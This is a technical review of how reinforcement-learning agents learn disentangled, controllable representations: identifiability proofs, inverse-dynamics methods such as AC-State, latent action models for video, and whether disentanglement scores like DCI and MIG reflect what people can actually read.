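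To score a representation, the researchers trained a small network to predict each factor from each feature separately. They measured its accuracy by *R*², the share of the factor's variation that it predicts. Because the taxi's position partly predicts where a riding passenger is, they also corrected for what the other true factors already predict. If the other factors give an *R*² of 0.4 and a feature gives 0.7, the corrected value is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. They then paired features with factors to maximize the pairs' average *R*². The first number in each cell below is that average, which should be 1. The second is the highest *R*² between any feature and a factor it was not paired with, which should be 0.

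| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.79 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.71 |
| GCL | 0.98 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.46 |
| DMS | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.22 / 0.52 |
| Markov state abstractions | 0.52 / 0.87 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.13 / 0.31 |

ACF has the highest average in every environment, but its lead is convincing mainly in FourRooms. There, the factor that an action affects depends on the agent's orientation, and DMS cannot represent this dependence because it assumes one fixed set of links. On Taxi and DoorKey, the 95 percent confidence intervals of ACF and GCL overlap. ACF also has the worst leak of the four methods on DoorKey, where at least one of its features carries a lot of information about a factor it was not paired with. Someone who named that feature after its paired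 factor would often misread it.

In a second test, the researchers replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much worse they could predict each factor. From this they computed modularity and compactness. ACF's average of the two scores was 1.00 on Grid2D, 0.63 on FourRooms, 0.56 on Taxi and 0.48 on DoorKey. The best other method reached 0.95, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.28, in the same order.

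Only Grid2D clearly meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem needs a continuous space, but the other environments have separate grid cells. In Taxi, the passenger moves only with the taxi, so no single action changes the passenger's position alone. In DoorKey, the agent can't control some factors, including the door's position. Yet on Grid2D, GCL did almost as well as ACF. ACF gained most where the theorem's conditions did not hold, so the experiments support the method more than they test the theorem.

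The researchers also retrained ACF on DoorKey with one loss missing at a time. The average match was 0.57 with all the losses, 0.51 without the ratio loss and 0.20 without the forward loss. The intervals for the first two overlap, so this test doesn't show that the ratio loss, the one that should encourage sparsity, helped. A version with separate energy functions but only the inverse and forward losses reached 0.49, well above the ordinary Markov state abstractions, so much of the improvement may come from giving each feature its own energy function. These figures are comparable only with one another, because in the main results the full method had a match of 0.49 and a leak of 0.71 on DoorKey, against 0.57 and 0.25 here.

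For each method and environment, the researchers tried 50 randomly chosen settings and reported the best results. Someone who didn't know the true factors would need another way to choose the settings. In their own experiments with DMS, Lachapelle and colleagues chose settings without using the true factors.

### Planning with the learned features

A representation might match the true factors and still be of little use to an agent, so the researchers also tested planning in Taxi. They kept the trained encoder fixed and trained models to predict the next representation and the reward. In one kind of model, every feature could depend on every other. For the other kind, they first used an algorithm called ENCO to find which features depend on which, then left out all other links. The agent planned by trying random sequences of actions in the model, or by repeatedly refining the better ones.

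Agents using expert-designed features earned the most reward on average over 20 episodes and five seeds, followed by agents using ACF's features. ENCO worked much better with ACF's features than with the other learned representations. The ranking by prediction error was slightly different, with GCL ahead of ACF. The researchers suspect that GCL's features are easier to predict because they leave out something the task requires. The planning result suggests that ACF separates the factors well enough for an algorithm that relies on separate factors, but it doesn't test whether a person could use them.

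ACF detects an action's effect only if it appears at the next step, so it would miss a switch that works after a delay. The researchers leave continuous control, where such delays are common, for later work. The factors also have to be visible in every observation, which excludes a key hidden behind a door. The researchers chose simple environments because the true factors are available there for comparison.

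### What other proofs require of the agent's actions

Causality researchers call an action on a factor an intervention. A hard, or perfect, intervention cuts the factor off from its usual causes, as when a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather. A soft, or imperfect, intervention only changes how the factor responds to them, as when someone opens a window and the room follows the outside temperature more closely. According to *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023), the vast majority of identifiability guarantees assume hard interventions on a single factor. ACF allows soft interventions, and the agent doesn't have to know beforehand which factor an action affects.

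Lachapelle and colleagues showed that recovering the true factors does not require each action to affect only one factor. They describe their theory as, loosely speaking, a formal justification for the original work's approach to controllable factors. Their example has a tree, a robot and a ball. A remote control moves the robot, the robot can kick the ball, and nothing moves the tree. A graph of this world, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, has few arrows. If a representation mixed the ball's position with the tree's, its graph would usually need more arrows. The method therefore learns the features and the graph together and penalises arrows.

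The theorem requires the true graph to have, for every factor, some combination of causes and effects that singles it out. Suppose one lever moves a gate and a lamp, a second moves the gate and a fan, and a third moves the lamp and the fan. No lever moves the gate alone, but the gate is the only object that the first two levers both move. The other pairs of levers single out the lamp and the fan in the same way. The proof for ACF doesn't cover this case, because it uses actions that each affect one factor.

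However, the theorem also requires each lever to move its two objects in varying proportions. The single lever that always adds one unit to both gate and lamp shows why. The graph needs two arrows from that lever if the features represent the gate and the lamp, but only one if they represent the sum and difference, because the lever never changes the difference. Penalising arrows would therefore favour the mixture. If the proportions varied from state to state, the lever would change the difference too, and the mixture would also need two arrows.

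Under the same theory, an agent can separate the factors just by watching, without acting, if each factor depends on its own past, no two factors influence each other in both directions, and the dynamics are complex enough.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with ten factors, which a random neural network turned into 20 observed numbers. The right amount of pressure towards sparse graphs improved disentanglement. With most of the other methods, a linear formula could recover the factors from the learned features, but individual features still mixed several factors. When the data violated an assumption of the theory, sparsity usually still helped, though less. It did not help on data that had no actions and whose dynamics varied too little.

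An extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026), removes the requirement that the graph single out every factor. Some factors may then remain mixed, as in the theorem of Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien. The theory still assumes that factors do not affect one another within a time step. The researchers consider this reasonable if the agent observes often enough, since no cause acts faster than light. But the assumption can fail with a slow camera, because a robot may hit a ball and the ball may start to roll between two frames.

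*BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the agent either interacts with a factor or doesn't, and that each factor behaves in one way in each case. Suppose a factor's expected value is 0 without interaction and 1 with it. Two such factors can have the expected values (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the first new feature has three possible expected values, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. A yes-or-no variable can't account for three values, so the method rejects the rotated features. It can therefore recover the factors in a case with bell-curve noise where many earlier methods fail.

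The learner doesn't need to know what each action affects, but two factors can't always respond to the same actions, and one can't respond exactly when the other doesn't. With four actions, there are 16 possible patterns of which actions a factor responds to. Responding to all of them and responding to none don't count, and the other 14 patterns form seven pairs of opposites, so four actions can be enough for seven factors. In general, *K* factors need as few as ⌊log₂ *K*⌋ + 2 suitable actions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The three levers also meet the requirement on response patterns, but the single lever doesn't, because it always moves the gate and lamp together. Lippe and colleagues also require the effect of an interaction to vary suitably, either with the factor's value or with the preceding state.

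Their most realistic test was iTHOR, a simulated kitchen with 18 factors, including the state of a microwave and the position of a plate. Their method received the position of the object the agent clicked on. Its average match with the true factors was 0.96, against 0.48 to 0.63 for three earlier methods. The method could also generate an image of a raw egg in a pan on a lit stove, although eggs in iTHOR cook at once. The features for the egg and the plate stayed partly mixed, probably because the two objects can't overlap and the agent can hold only one at a time. In CausalWorld, where a robot with three fingers touches a cube, the match was 0.97, but the researchers scored the cube's position, rotation and speed as one group because the same touches affect all three.

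Lippe and colleagues contrast this setting with work by Ahuja, Hartford, Bengio and others, who learn from pairs of images in which an unknown subset of the factors has changed and the rest have stayed exactly the same. An agent can rarely collect such pairs in a world that keeps moving. It can choose its behaviour, but most of this theory assumes that the data already exist. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the requirement on longer skills instead of single actions, and these skills must be varied enough to cover every dimension of the representation.

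### What identification leaves to the reader

These proofs show that the factors can be recovered "up to permutation and factor-wise transformation". Permutation means that the features can come in any order. Even if each of six features for Taxi perfectly follows one factor, there are 720 ways to match the features to names. To find the right match, Lippe and colleagues suggest labelling a few samples with the factors the agent interacted with, since their method also learns these interactions. In one set of experiments, the method's yes-or-no interaction variables scored 98 percent against the true interactions on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses.

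A factor-wise transformation can change the scale and direction of each feature. ACF's features lie between −1 and 1, so a reader can't tell from a value of 0.3 which column the agent is in, or even whether higher values mean further right. But for a continuous factor, the transformation has to be smooth and invertible, so the feature always rises or always falls as the factor increases. This rules out anything like the shuffled column feature. If a person thinks in terms of the true factors, the features are then aligned in the sense of Marconato and colleagues.

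For a categorical factor, however, identification does not fix which feature value stands for which category. In FourRooms, the agent can face north, east, south or west, and a feature's four values could be matched to these directions in any of 24 ways. All 24 satisfy the definition of identification, which requires only an invertible function. A reader would have to learn the value for each direction separately. The same is true, in principle, of the columns of a grid.

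Even for continuous factors, a feature's scale may differ from place to place. In a U-shaped corridor, with two upright arms joined at the bottom, a feature could follow height in both arms but rise twice as fast in the upper part of the right arm. The conditions of ACF's theorem don't seem to exclude this, because at each point the feature depends only on height and the agent can't pass directly from one arm to the other. The proof shows that the same feature follows height throughout a connected space, but not that the same height always gives the same value. Someone who learned to read the feature in the left arm would misjudge heights in the upper part of the right one. An open rectangular board doesn't have this problem.

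The theorems also start from a set of factors that someone has assumed, and "true" refers to those factors. Lachapelle and colleagues base their definition of disentanglement on the existence of a "ground-truth" function from natural factors to observations. ACF's theorem also needs factors that the actions affect one at a time. For an agent that can only move diagonally, those would be the diagonals, not column and row. Programmers chose both the variables and the actions in the benchmarks, so when ACF's features match the variables of Grid2D, they match a description that people had already found natural.

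In one of Lippe and colleagues' tests, the true factors differ from what a person would see. The image is a patchwork of coloured tiles, and a robot arm changes one hidden variable when it touches a tile. A random network mixes the hidden variables before they appear as colours, so a single touch can change several tiles. BISCUIT recovered the hidden variables accurately. The competing methods often learned the colours instead, which counts as an error in this test. A person would presumably describe the picture by its colours too.

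## What becomes of the things the agent cannot control

The proof for ACF assumes that each factor is affected by at least one action. Much of what a person would mention about a scene does not meet this assumption, including walls, weather and other people. The reconstruction error in the 2017 objective kept such things in the representation, but it did not determine which axes they would lie along. Many later methods have no decoder, so something else must keep what the agent cannot control in the representation.

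Suppose the small board also has a gate that opens and shuts by itself, blocking the square while it is shut, and a lamp in the corner that flickers. The gate and the lamp are both exogenous variables, meaning that they change without regard to the agent's actions. But the gate affects what a push does, and the lamp doesn't. Bastankhah and colleagues define this difference by splitting the state into three parts, *y*, *w* and *e*:

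*p*(next state | state, *a*) = *p*(*y*′ | *y*, *w*, *a*) · *p*(*w*′ | *w*) · *p*(*e*′ | *e*).

Here *y* is the square's position, *w* is the gate and *e* is the lamp. An agent whose only goal is to move the square needs *y* and *w*, but someone who wants to know what is happening on the board may also need *e*.

### Inferring the action from its result

In inverse dynamics, the task behind one of ACF's losses, researchers train an encoder together with a second network. The second network receives the representations of two observations and guesses the action that led from one to the other. If the square has moved one column to the right, the network should guess "right", and information about the lamp does not help with this guess.

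Bayes' rule shows why. Let *s* stand for *y* and *w* together, and suppose the policy *π* ignores the lamp. The probability that the agent took action *a* is then

*π*(*a*|*s*) *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *T*ₑ(*e*′|*e*) / Σ_b *π*(*b*|*s*) *T*(*s*′|*s*, *b*) *T*ₑ(*e*′|*e*),

where *T* and *T*ₑ give the probabilities of the next *s* and the next *e*. The lamp's term is the same for every action, so it cancels, much as unaffected factors cancel in ACF's ratio. An encoder with limited room can therefore leave out the lamp at no cost.

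Predicting one action at a time can also lose information about things the agent does control. For example, an encoder could label the six columns of a corridor 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A move to the right changes the label from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1, and a move to the left does the reverse. A push against an end leaves the label unchanged, at 1 on the left or 3 on the right. The labels before and after an action therefore always identify it, but a reader could not use them to tell column 1 from column 4.

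In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) observed a similar failure on a real robot arm with nine positions. A one-step inverse model merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions. An autoencoder instead merged positions that looked alike.

Their own method, AC-State, predicts the first action on a path of several steps. For observations *o*ₜ and *o*ₜ₊ₖ, which are *k* steps apart, it minimises

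−log *P*(*a*ₜ | *f*(*o*ₜ), *f*(*o*ₜ₊ₖ), *k*),

with *k* drawn at random between 1 and a maximum *K*. In the corridor, suppose the square starts in column 2 and the agent pushes twice. The square can end in column 1 only if the first push was to the left, and in column 4 only if it was to the right. Giving these two columns the same label would now make the guess worse.

An encoder that copied the whole observation would also allow the best possible guesses, so AC-State needs a bottleneck. In theory, it picks the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those with the lowest error. In practice, Lamb and colleagues penalise the amount of information in the representation, then replace the representation with the nearest entry in a finite list. On the robot arm, this recovered all nine positions exactly.

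In another test, nine mazes stood side by side, each with its own agent. Trained on the actions of one agent, AC-State learned where that agent was and discarded information about the other eight mazes. Someone reading the result could follow that agent precisely but could not tell that the others existed. The method is meant to discard what the agent cannot control, and Lamb and colleagues expect this to improve planning, exploration and interpretability.

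The reader gets a set of numbered states and a map of which action leads from one to another. On the small board with 121 positions, the map would have the shape of the board, and a person who drew it might well recognise it. But no feature would represent the column or the row, since each position is just a separate entry in the list. With three movable squares that could overlap, the list would grow to about 1.8 million entries, while six features would be enough to describe the same board. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list becomes infeasible for a robot that handles several objects.

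### The guarantee and its counterexamples

Lamb and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and several conditions, AC-State recovers the control-relevant part of the world and nothing else. There must be a finite number of relevant states, and each action must always have the same result in a given relevant state. The agent must be able to get from any relevant state to any other in at most *D* steps, for some finite *D*. The data must cover the relevant states and actions, and the policy used to collect the data must not depend on anything irrelevant.

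Lamb and colleagues count an obstacle that blocks the robot arm as relevant, so the method is supposed to keep walls and gates. But the conditions exclude many walls and gates that vary. If every episode has a different maze, no action takes the agent from one maze to another, so there is no such *D*. If the gate opens at random, the result of a push towards it is uncertain. Lamb and colleagues say AC-State is still usable when results are uncertain, but part of the proof then fails. The guarantee is therefore clearest for the lamp, which the method discards.

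Even when the conditions hold, the original proof has a gap. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with four states, A to D, where the agent has a choice only in A. Starting from A, it can be in B or D after one step, in C or A after two, and in A, B or D after three. C and D never appear at the same step, so a network given the number of steps does not need to distinguish them. After four steps both are possible, and the agent's first action determines which one it can reach. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most three steps, so AC-State uses *K* = 3 and merges C and D, even though the agent can choose between them.

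Levine and colleagues define the witness distance between two states as the smallest *k* for which some starting state can lead to both in exactly *k* steps. Lamb and colleagues had implicitly assumed that this distance never exceeds *D*. Levine and colleagues prove that, when it is finite, it is at most 2*D*² + *D*, which is 21 for the four-state example. They also construct worlds where AC-State fails for any *K* below roughly *D*²/2, so the bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

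The witness distance can also be infinite. Suppose a chess piece must move one square horizontally or vertically each turn. It is on its original colour after an even number of moves and on the other colour after an odd number, so no starting square leads to both a black square and a white square in the same number of moves. Such dynamics are called periodic, and AC-State may merge states from different phases of the cycle however large *K* is.

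Levine and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which is low when the current code and the action predict the next code. They prove that any encoder that minimises both losses is correct, provided *K* is large enough. The second loss would also expose the shared label in the corridor, because a push to the left leaves a square in column 1 where it is but moves a square in column 4 to column 3. In a periodic maze with image observations, the corrected method learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs, and AC-State did so in 1 of 20. In an ordinary maze, both methods succeeded in all 20 runs.

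The researchers call the failures "edge cases" because one state where the agent can stay put is enough for AC-State to work with *K* = *D*. The small board has such states along its edges. The more lasting difficulty for a reader may be that the smallest correct representation is not always unique. Two correct encoders could divide the same observations differently, so someone who had learned to read one would have to start again with the other.

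### When the agent watches the lamp

The cancellation in Bayes' rule depends on a policy that ignores the lamp. Suppose instead that the agent pushes right nine times in ten when the lamp is lit, and left nine times in ten when it is dark. It then makes a second push at random, and the square ends up where it started. If we don't know whether the lamp was lit, the first push is equally likely to have been left or right, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the lamp's state reduces this to 0.47 bits. To allow the best guesses, an encoder now has to keep the lamp's state, even though the lamp has no effect on the square.

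Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional maze whose observations included one number that was pure noise. The policies that collected the data mixed movement towards a fixed goal with a noise-dependent push in a fixed direction. They trained AC-State on three data sets, from policies that were 95, 60 and 20 percent independent of the noise. The representation largely ignored the noise at 95 percent, but increasingly encoded it at 60 and 20 percent.

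This isn't entirely a defect for someone inspecting an agent. If the lamp turns up in a representation learned from the agent's own behaviour, the agent may have been paying attention to it. But there are other possible explanations, such as imperfect training, and the feature wouldn't show what the lamp does.

A random policy satisfies the condition automatically, but it may explore badly. In one of Lamb and colleagues' mazes, a third of the actions sent the agent back to the top left corner, and random behaviour failed to cover the maze. They got better coverage by planning routes with the learned states. These plans depend on the encoder, so any noise it has picked up can affect the policy that collects its next data.

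Bastankhah and colleagues propose using empowerment to avoid this problem. They prove that at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores the lamp, and they also assume that the agent uses no more information than it needs. In three simulated environments with added noise, the learned representation varied at least about a thousand times more with the relevant dimensions than with the noise. This makes the representation cleaner for control, but it does not help a person who wants to know about the lamp.

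### Inverse dynamics in current world models

Recent work also uses inverse dynamics for a different purpose. A world model predicts what will follow an action, and many current ones predict the next representation instead of the next image. If researchers train the encoder and the predictor together, the encoder can make the task trivial by giving every observation the same representation. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevent this collapse by adding one-step inverse dynamics, so that training minimises

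‖*ẑ*′ − *z*′‖² + λ‖*â* − *a*‖²,

where *ẑ*′ is the predicted next representation and *â* the guessed action. An encoder with constant output would leave only one possible guess for every action, and the second term would stay high.

One experiment tested what the encoder keeps in a world of coloured dots on a white background. With a single dot that the agent could move anywhere, almost all the variation in the representation's 64 numbers lay along two directions. A regular grid of dot positions became a nearly square, rotated grid in the representation. The next tests changed which dots the agent controlled.

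| Dots on the screen | Dimensions the agent controls |
|---|---|
| Two dots that move separately | 4 |
| Two dots that always move together | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one that moves at random | 2 |
| Two separate dots, one pair that moves together, one random dot | 6 |

In each case, the number of important directions in the representation matched the second column. The random dot disappeared, and the pair that moved together took up no more directions than a single dot, like the gate and lamp on one lever. Ivashkov and colleagues welcome this result. They cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each organism lives in a world shaped by its own senses and movements, and conclude that the world should look different to different creatures. By the same reasoning, it may look different to the agent and to the person reading its features.

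Ivashkov and colleagues call the learned representations compact and interpretable. The dot experiments support "compact" well. On "interpretable", the plots show that neighbouring positions stay neighbours, which would help a person predict the representation of a new position. But the axes are rotated, the controlled dots were known beforehand, and a person reading the representation would not learn that there was another dot on the screen. They also point out that the guarantees for multi-step methods don't carry over to their setting, which has continuous states and one-step prediction.

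### Keeping two parts side by side

Instead of discarding what the agent cannot control, a model can store it separately. Sawada had already added a second network for uncontrollable objects in 2018. Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, develop this idea without redrawing the picture. Their encoder divides its output into a controllable part, *zᶜ*, and an uncontrollable part, *zᵘ*, and each part has its own predictor:

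*ẑᶜ*ₜ₊₁ = *zᶜ*ₜ + *T*_c(*zᶜ*ₜ, *zᵘ*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

*ẑᵘ*ₜ₊₁ = *zᵘ*ₜ + *T*_u(*zᵘ*ₜ).

Only the first predictor receives the action. If *zᵘ* contained the square's position, the second predictor could not predict where the next action would move the square, and training to reduce that error would remove the position from *zᵘ*. The first predictor also receives *zᵘ*, because it needs information about walls to predict whether a move will succeed. During training, the researchers prevent the first predictor's error from changing *zᵘ*, which would otherwise come to encode information about the agent.

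Kooi and colleagues add a contrastive loss, exp(−*C*‖*z* − *z̄*‖), to prevent the collapse that Ivashkov and colleagues guard against. Here *z* and *z̄* are the representations of two observations from the same batch. With *C* = 5, a pair at distance 0.1 adds 0.61 to the loss and a pair at distance 1 adds only 0.007, so training pushes the representations apart.

The predictors alone don't keep uncontrollable things out of *zᶜ*. A predictor that receives the action can predict a falling ball just as well as one that doesn't, so if *zᶜ* has a spare dimension, it can encode the ball too. An adversarial loss removes the ball from *zᶜ* by training another network to predict *zᵘ* from *zᶜ*, and training the encoder to make those predictions worse.

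The researchers used three environments:

| Environment | What the agent controls | What it doesn't control | Numbers in *zᶜ* and *zᵘ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed mazes | its position | which of the four wall layouts it is in | 2 and 1 |
| Catcher | a paddle that moves left and right | a falling ball | 2 and 36 |
| Random mazes | its position | walls, with over 25 million possible layouts | 2 and 36 |

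In the four mazes, *zᵘ* took a different value for each wall layout, and *zᶜ* laid out the positions in the plane. In Catcher, *zᶜ* had one more number than the paddle needed, and the adversarial loss kept the ball's effect on *zᶜ* negligible. In the random mazes, the researchers arranged the 36 numbers of *zᵘ* as a 6-by-6 map, which showed the structure of the walls.

In the planning test, the agent had 50 steps to find a key in a new random maze. The researchers froze the trained encoder and let the agent plan three steps ahead in *zᶜ*. They held *zᵘ* fixed because they knew the walls don't move. This agent did better than one with the same encoder but no planning, and better than one whose encoder learned from the reward alone. Those two agents performed about equally well, so the readable-looking representation did not reduce performance in this task.

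When the researchers replaced the action-conditioned predictor with one-step inverse dynamics, the orderly layout of *zᶜ* disappeared and the agent performed poorly. In a dead end where the agent can only move left, three of its four actions leave it in place, so the result doesn't show which of the three it chose. A forward predictor avoids this problem because it is given the action and only has to predict that the agent stays put. This is evidence against one-step inverse dynamics, but the experiment didn't test AC-State's multi-step version.

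Kooi and colleagues describe the resulting representations as "easily interpretable", based on plots that they made and read themselves, next to the true images. They also chose the training settings by "manual (human) inspection" of the plots, and set the sizes of the two parts using what they knew about each environment. Human judgement therefore played a larger part than in most of the work on controllable factors. Because they chose settings that looked readable, their results show that the method can produce readable features, but are weak evidence of how often it does so when nobody knows what to look for. They suggest that a person would navigate the maze much better with their representation than with the one trained on reward. This would be easy to test, but they report no such test.

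The researchers also report that the order and sign of the features change with the random seed. They expect finding a given factor to become much harder as the number of factors grows, and they note that in complex worlds, controllability may be a matter of degree.

Their losses assume that the next state is certain, which matters for unpredictable things such as weather and other people. A ball that falls at a steady speed is easy to predict from its position, but representing a lamp that flickers at random would raise the second predictor's error. The contrastive loss might still favour keeping the lamp. None of the three environments has an uncontrollable object that keeps moving unpredictably. The method represents walls separately, but its experiments don't show what would happen to the other agents that Lamb and colleagues' method discards.

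### Video without recorded actions

All these methods use a record of the agent's actions. Most video has no such record, and making one for robots is expensive. Researchers try to infer the missing actions with latent action models. An inverse model turns two successive frames, *o* and *o*′, into a short code *z*, the latent action, and a forward model uses *o* and *z* to predict *o*′. Researchers then use the codes in place of recorded actions to train robots or world models.

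Inverse dynamics selects different information when the actions are not recorded. The lamp is useless for guessing a recorded push, but a code learned without recorded actions has to contain whatever helps predict the next frame, including the lamp going out. In video from a head-mounted camera, the codes tend to describe the camera's movement.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, analyse this for a model made of linear maps. They write each observation as *h*(*s*, *ξ*), where *s* is the agent's state and *ξ* the background, and split the change between frames in two:

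*o*′ − *o* = [*h*(*s*′, *ξ*) − *h*(*s*, *ξ*)] + [*h*(*s*′, *ξ*′) − *h*(*s*′, *ξ*)].

The first bracket is the effect of the action with the background fixed, and the second is the effect of the background change after the agent has moved. The code is the forward model's only source of information about the new background, *ξ*′. Lee and colleagues prove that if background changes can shift the observation in every direction, every code that minimises the prediction error depends on *ξ*′.

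They tested this on a trained model, using robot videos in which other researchers had replaced the robot with a simulated one of a different type making the same movements. They inferred a code from a frame with the original robot followed by a frame with the replacement, then gave the forward model the original frame and this code. The output looked like the replacement, whereas a code for the movement alone would have produced the original robot in its new pose. The output's match with the correct next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, or roughly five times the squared error. Its match with the replacement's frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model saw the replacement throughout.

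A person who tried to name such a code from examples would therefore see robots change type as well as move. Lee and colleagues explain why three kinds of remedy help:

- An encoder can respond less to the background. The average squared disturbance is the chance that the background changes multiplied by the average squared shift when it does. If the lamp changes in one step out of ten and shifts the representation by 2, the disturbance is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. An encoder that halves the shift reduces it to 0.1.
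- Training can also require the code to predict something that the background affects less, such as a small number of recorded actions.
- Training can exchange codes between scenes that show the same movement against different backgrounds, and require each code to work in both.

*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) takes the first of these approaches. Its method, Agent-State LAM, compresses each frame into a short list meant to describe the agent's pose, and infers latent actions from changes in that list. It learns what to put in the list through a matching task, in which each list is used to pick out its own frame from nearby frames of the same video. The comparison uses the best-matching patches anywhere in each frame, so the robot's paint matches all the frames equally well even when the robot has moved, as does a table in the background.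 Neither helps identify the right frame, but the pose does.

They tested it on simulated bodies moving in front of natural video and compared it with LAPO, which predicts pixels, and LAOM, which predicts learned features. The action errors below are for a one-legged hopper, and the other figures are averages over four bodies.

| Method | Error in recovering the true action | Closest match has nearly the same pose, despite a new background | Background's share of the code's response to motion | Change in the representation when only the agent's colour changes |
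|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 16.55 | 18% | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| LAOM | 2.70 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Agent-State LAM | 1.14 | 63% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| LAOM with 128,000 action labels | 0.78 | 56% | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Agent-State LAM does much better than the other methods without labels. In the last row, LAOM with labels recovers the hopper's action more accurately than Agent-State LAM, but a quarter of LAOM's response to motion still comes from the background. So a code that scores well on recovering actions may still encode other things. Even a code with a low background share may be hard to read, since a single number could mix the angles of several joints.

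These measurements don't involve people. Lee and colleagues judge a code by how well a linear formula recovers the true action from it, and Xie and colleagues add the tests of pose, background and colour. A linear formula can recover an action even when it is spread across many numbers that no person could read. Agent-State LAM deliberately removes the scenery and the agent's appearance, so a reader would need another source for both.

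*PlaySlot* (Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2025) keeps more of the scene. Its model gives each object in a video its own vector, called a slot, which is one approach to the binding problem. It then infers latent actions from how the slots change. Each latent action is the sum of an action prototype, chosen from a short list, and a continuous adjustment. A prototype might stand for "move left" or "go up", and the adjustment covers how moves of that kind differ from one another.

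Villar-Corrales and Behnke argue that this makes predictions easier to interpret and control. A user can supply a latent action and watch the video that the model generates, much as one could run a policy to find out what its feature means. This would be a convenient way to test readers, who could name a prototype after watching a few videos and then predict its effect in a new scene. The word "action" may mislead them, however, because one version of the model infers a latent action for every slot, even for a ball that rolls by itself.

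## Whether disentanglement scores track what people understand

Kooi and colleagues called their features interpretable after looking at plots of them. Most other papers on controllable features compare the features with known factors and report a score. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) uses such scores as measures of interpretability. One of them, the targeted change index, resembles selectivity and measures whether swapping one part of a representation mainly changes the behaviour that part should describe. A high score is evidence of readability only if people find high-scoring features easier to read, which researchers have rarely tested.

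### Three families of score

Carbonneau and colleagues sort the scores that use known factors into three families: intervention-based, predictor-based and information-based.

Intervention-based scores hold a factor fixed and measure how the features behave. For the FactorVAE score, researchers collect observations that share one value of a factor, such as column 3, while everything else varies. They then pick the feature that varies least compared with its usual variation, which is the feature *i* with the smallest value of

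Var(*fᵢ* | factor fixed) / Var(*fᵢ*).

After many rounds with different factors, a simple classifier predicts the fixed factor from the chosen feature, and its accuracy is the score. On the small board with the column fixed, *x* doesn't vary and *y* varies as much as usual, so *x* correctly identifies the column.

Predictor-based scores train a program to predict each factor from the features, then examine which features it used. The best known is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Let *Pᵢⱼ* be the share of feature *i*'s total importance that comes from predicting factor *j*. With *K* factors, the disentanglement of feature *i* is

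*Dᵢ* = 1 + Σⱼ *Pᵢⱼ* log_K *Pᵢⱼ*.

With two factors, a feature that matters for only one of them scores 1, a feature whose importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.53, and a feature with an even split scores 0. The overall score averages these, giving more weight to more important features.

Information-based scores use mutual information directly. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two features that carry the most information about a factor:

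(*I*(best feature; factor) − *I*(second-best feature; factor)) / *H*(factor),

where *H* is the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors.

The three scores can disagree even on a four-by-four board. The table assumes ideal predictors, and the FactorVAE score is scaled so that guessing gets 0.

| Representation | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column and row | 1 | 1 | 1 |
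| One feature per direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell number (1 to 16) and a constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turned axes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have opposite scores. With one feature per direction, two features carry the full two bits about the column, so there is no gap between them and MIG is 0. With the cell number and a constant, the first feature carries all the information about both factors and the second carries none, so the gap is as large as it can be. The cell number therefore scores higher on MIG, while one feature per direction scores higher on the other two measures. The first grid experiment of 2017 produced the one-feature-per-direction kind of representation, so the original evidence for controllable features would look excellent on those two measures and worthless on MIG.

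Trained models show similar reversals. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on video, audio and other sequential data. To compute one of their scores, M-Swap, they keep the features for one factor, change the rest, decode the result and check which properties changed. They also tested a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its representation. On videos of coloured 3D shapes, a model called SKD scored higher than the β-VAE on M-Swap, 0.80 to 0.72, but lower on a DCI measure of modularity, 0.23 to 0.54. Someone choosing the more readable model would have to decide beforehand which score to trust.

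Carbonneau and colleagues describe a similar problem in the large study by Locatello and colleagues. Five of the study's six scores correlated with one another on dSprites, the data set of simple white shapes, but only mildly on more realistic data. Even scores that correlate can select different models.

Like modularity and compactness, all these scores need a list of true factors and labels for them. The FactorVAE score also needs many observations with one factor held fixed, which usually requires a simulator.

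### What a perfect score can hide

Like modularity and compactness, all three scores give full marks to the shuffled column feature (3, 1, 4, 2), provided that DCI uses a flexible predictor such as a decision tree. A linear predictor would give a very different result, because the feature has exactly zero correlation with the column. DCI with linear predictors would therefore come closer to measuring what a reader needs. However, Carbonneau and colleagues generally recommend scores that assume nothing about the shape of the relationship. This is sensible for measuring information, but it also removes the penalty for a code that people would have to memorise.

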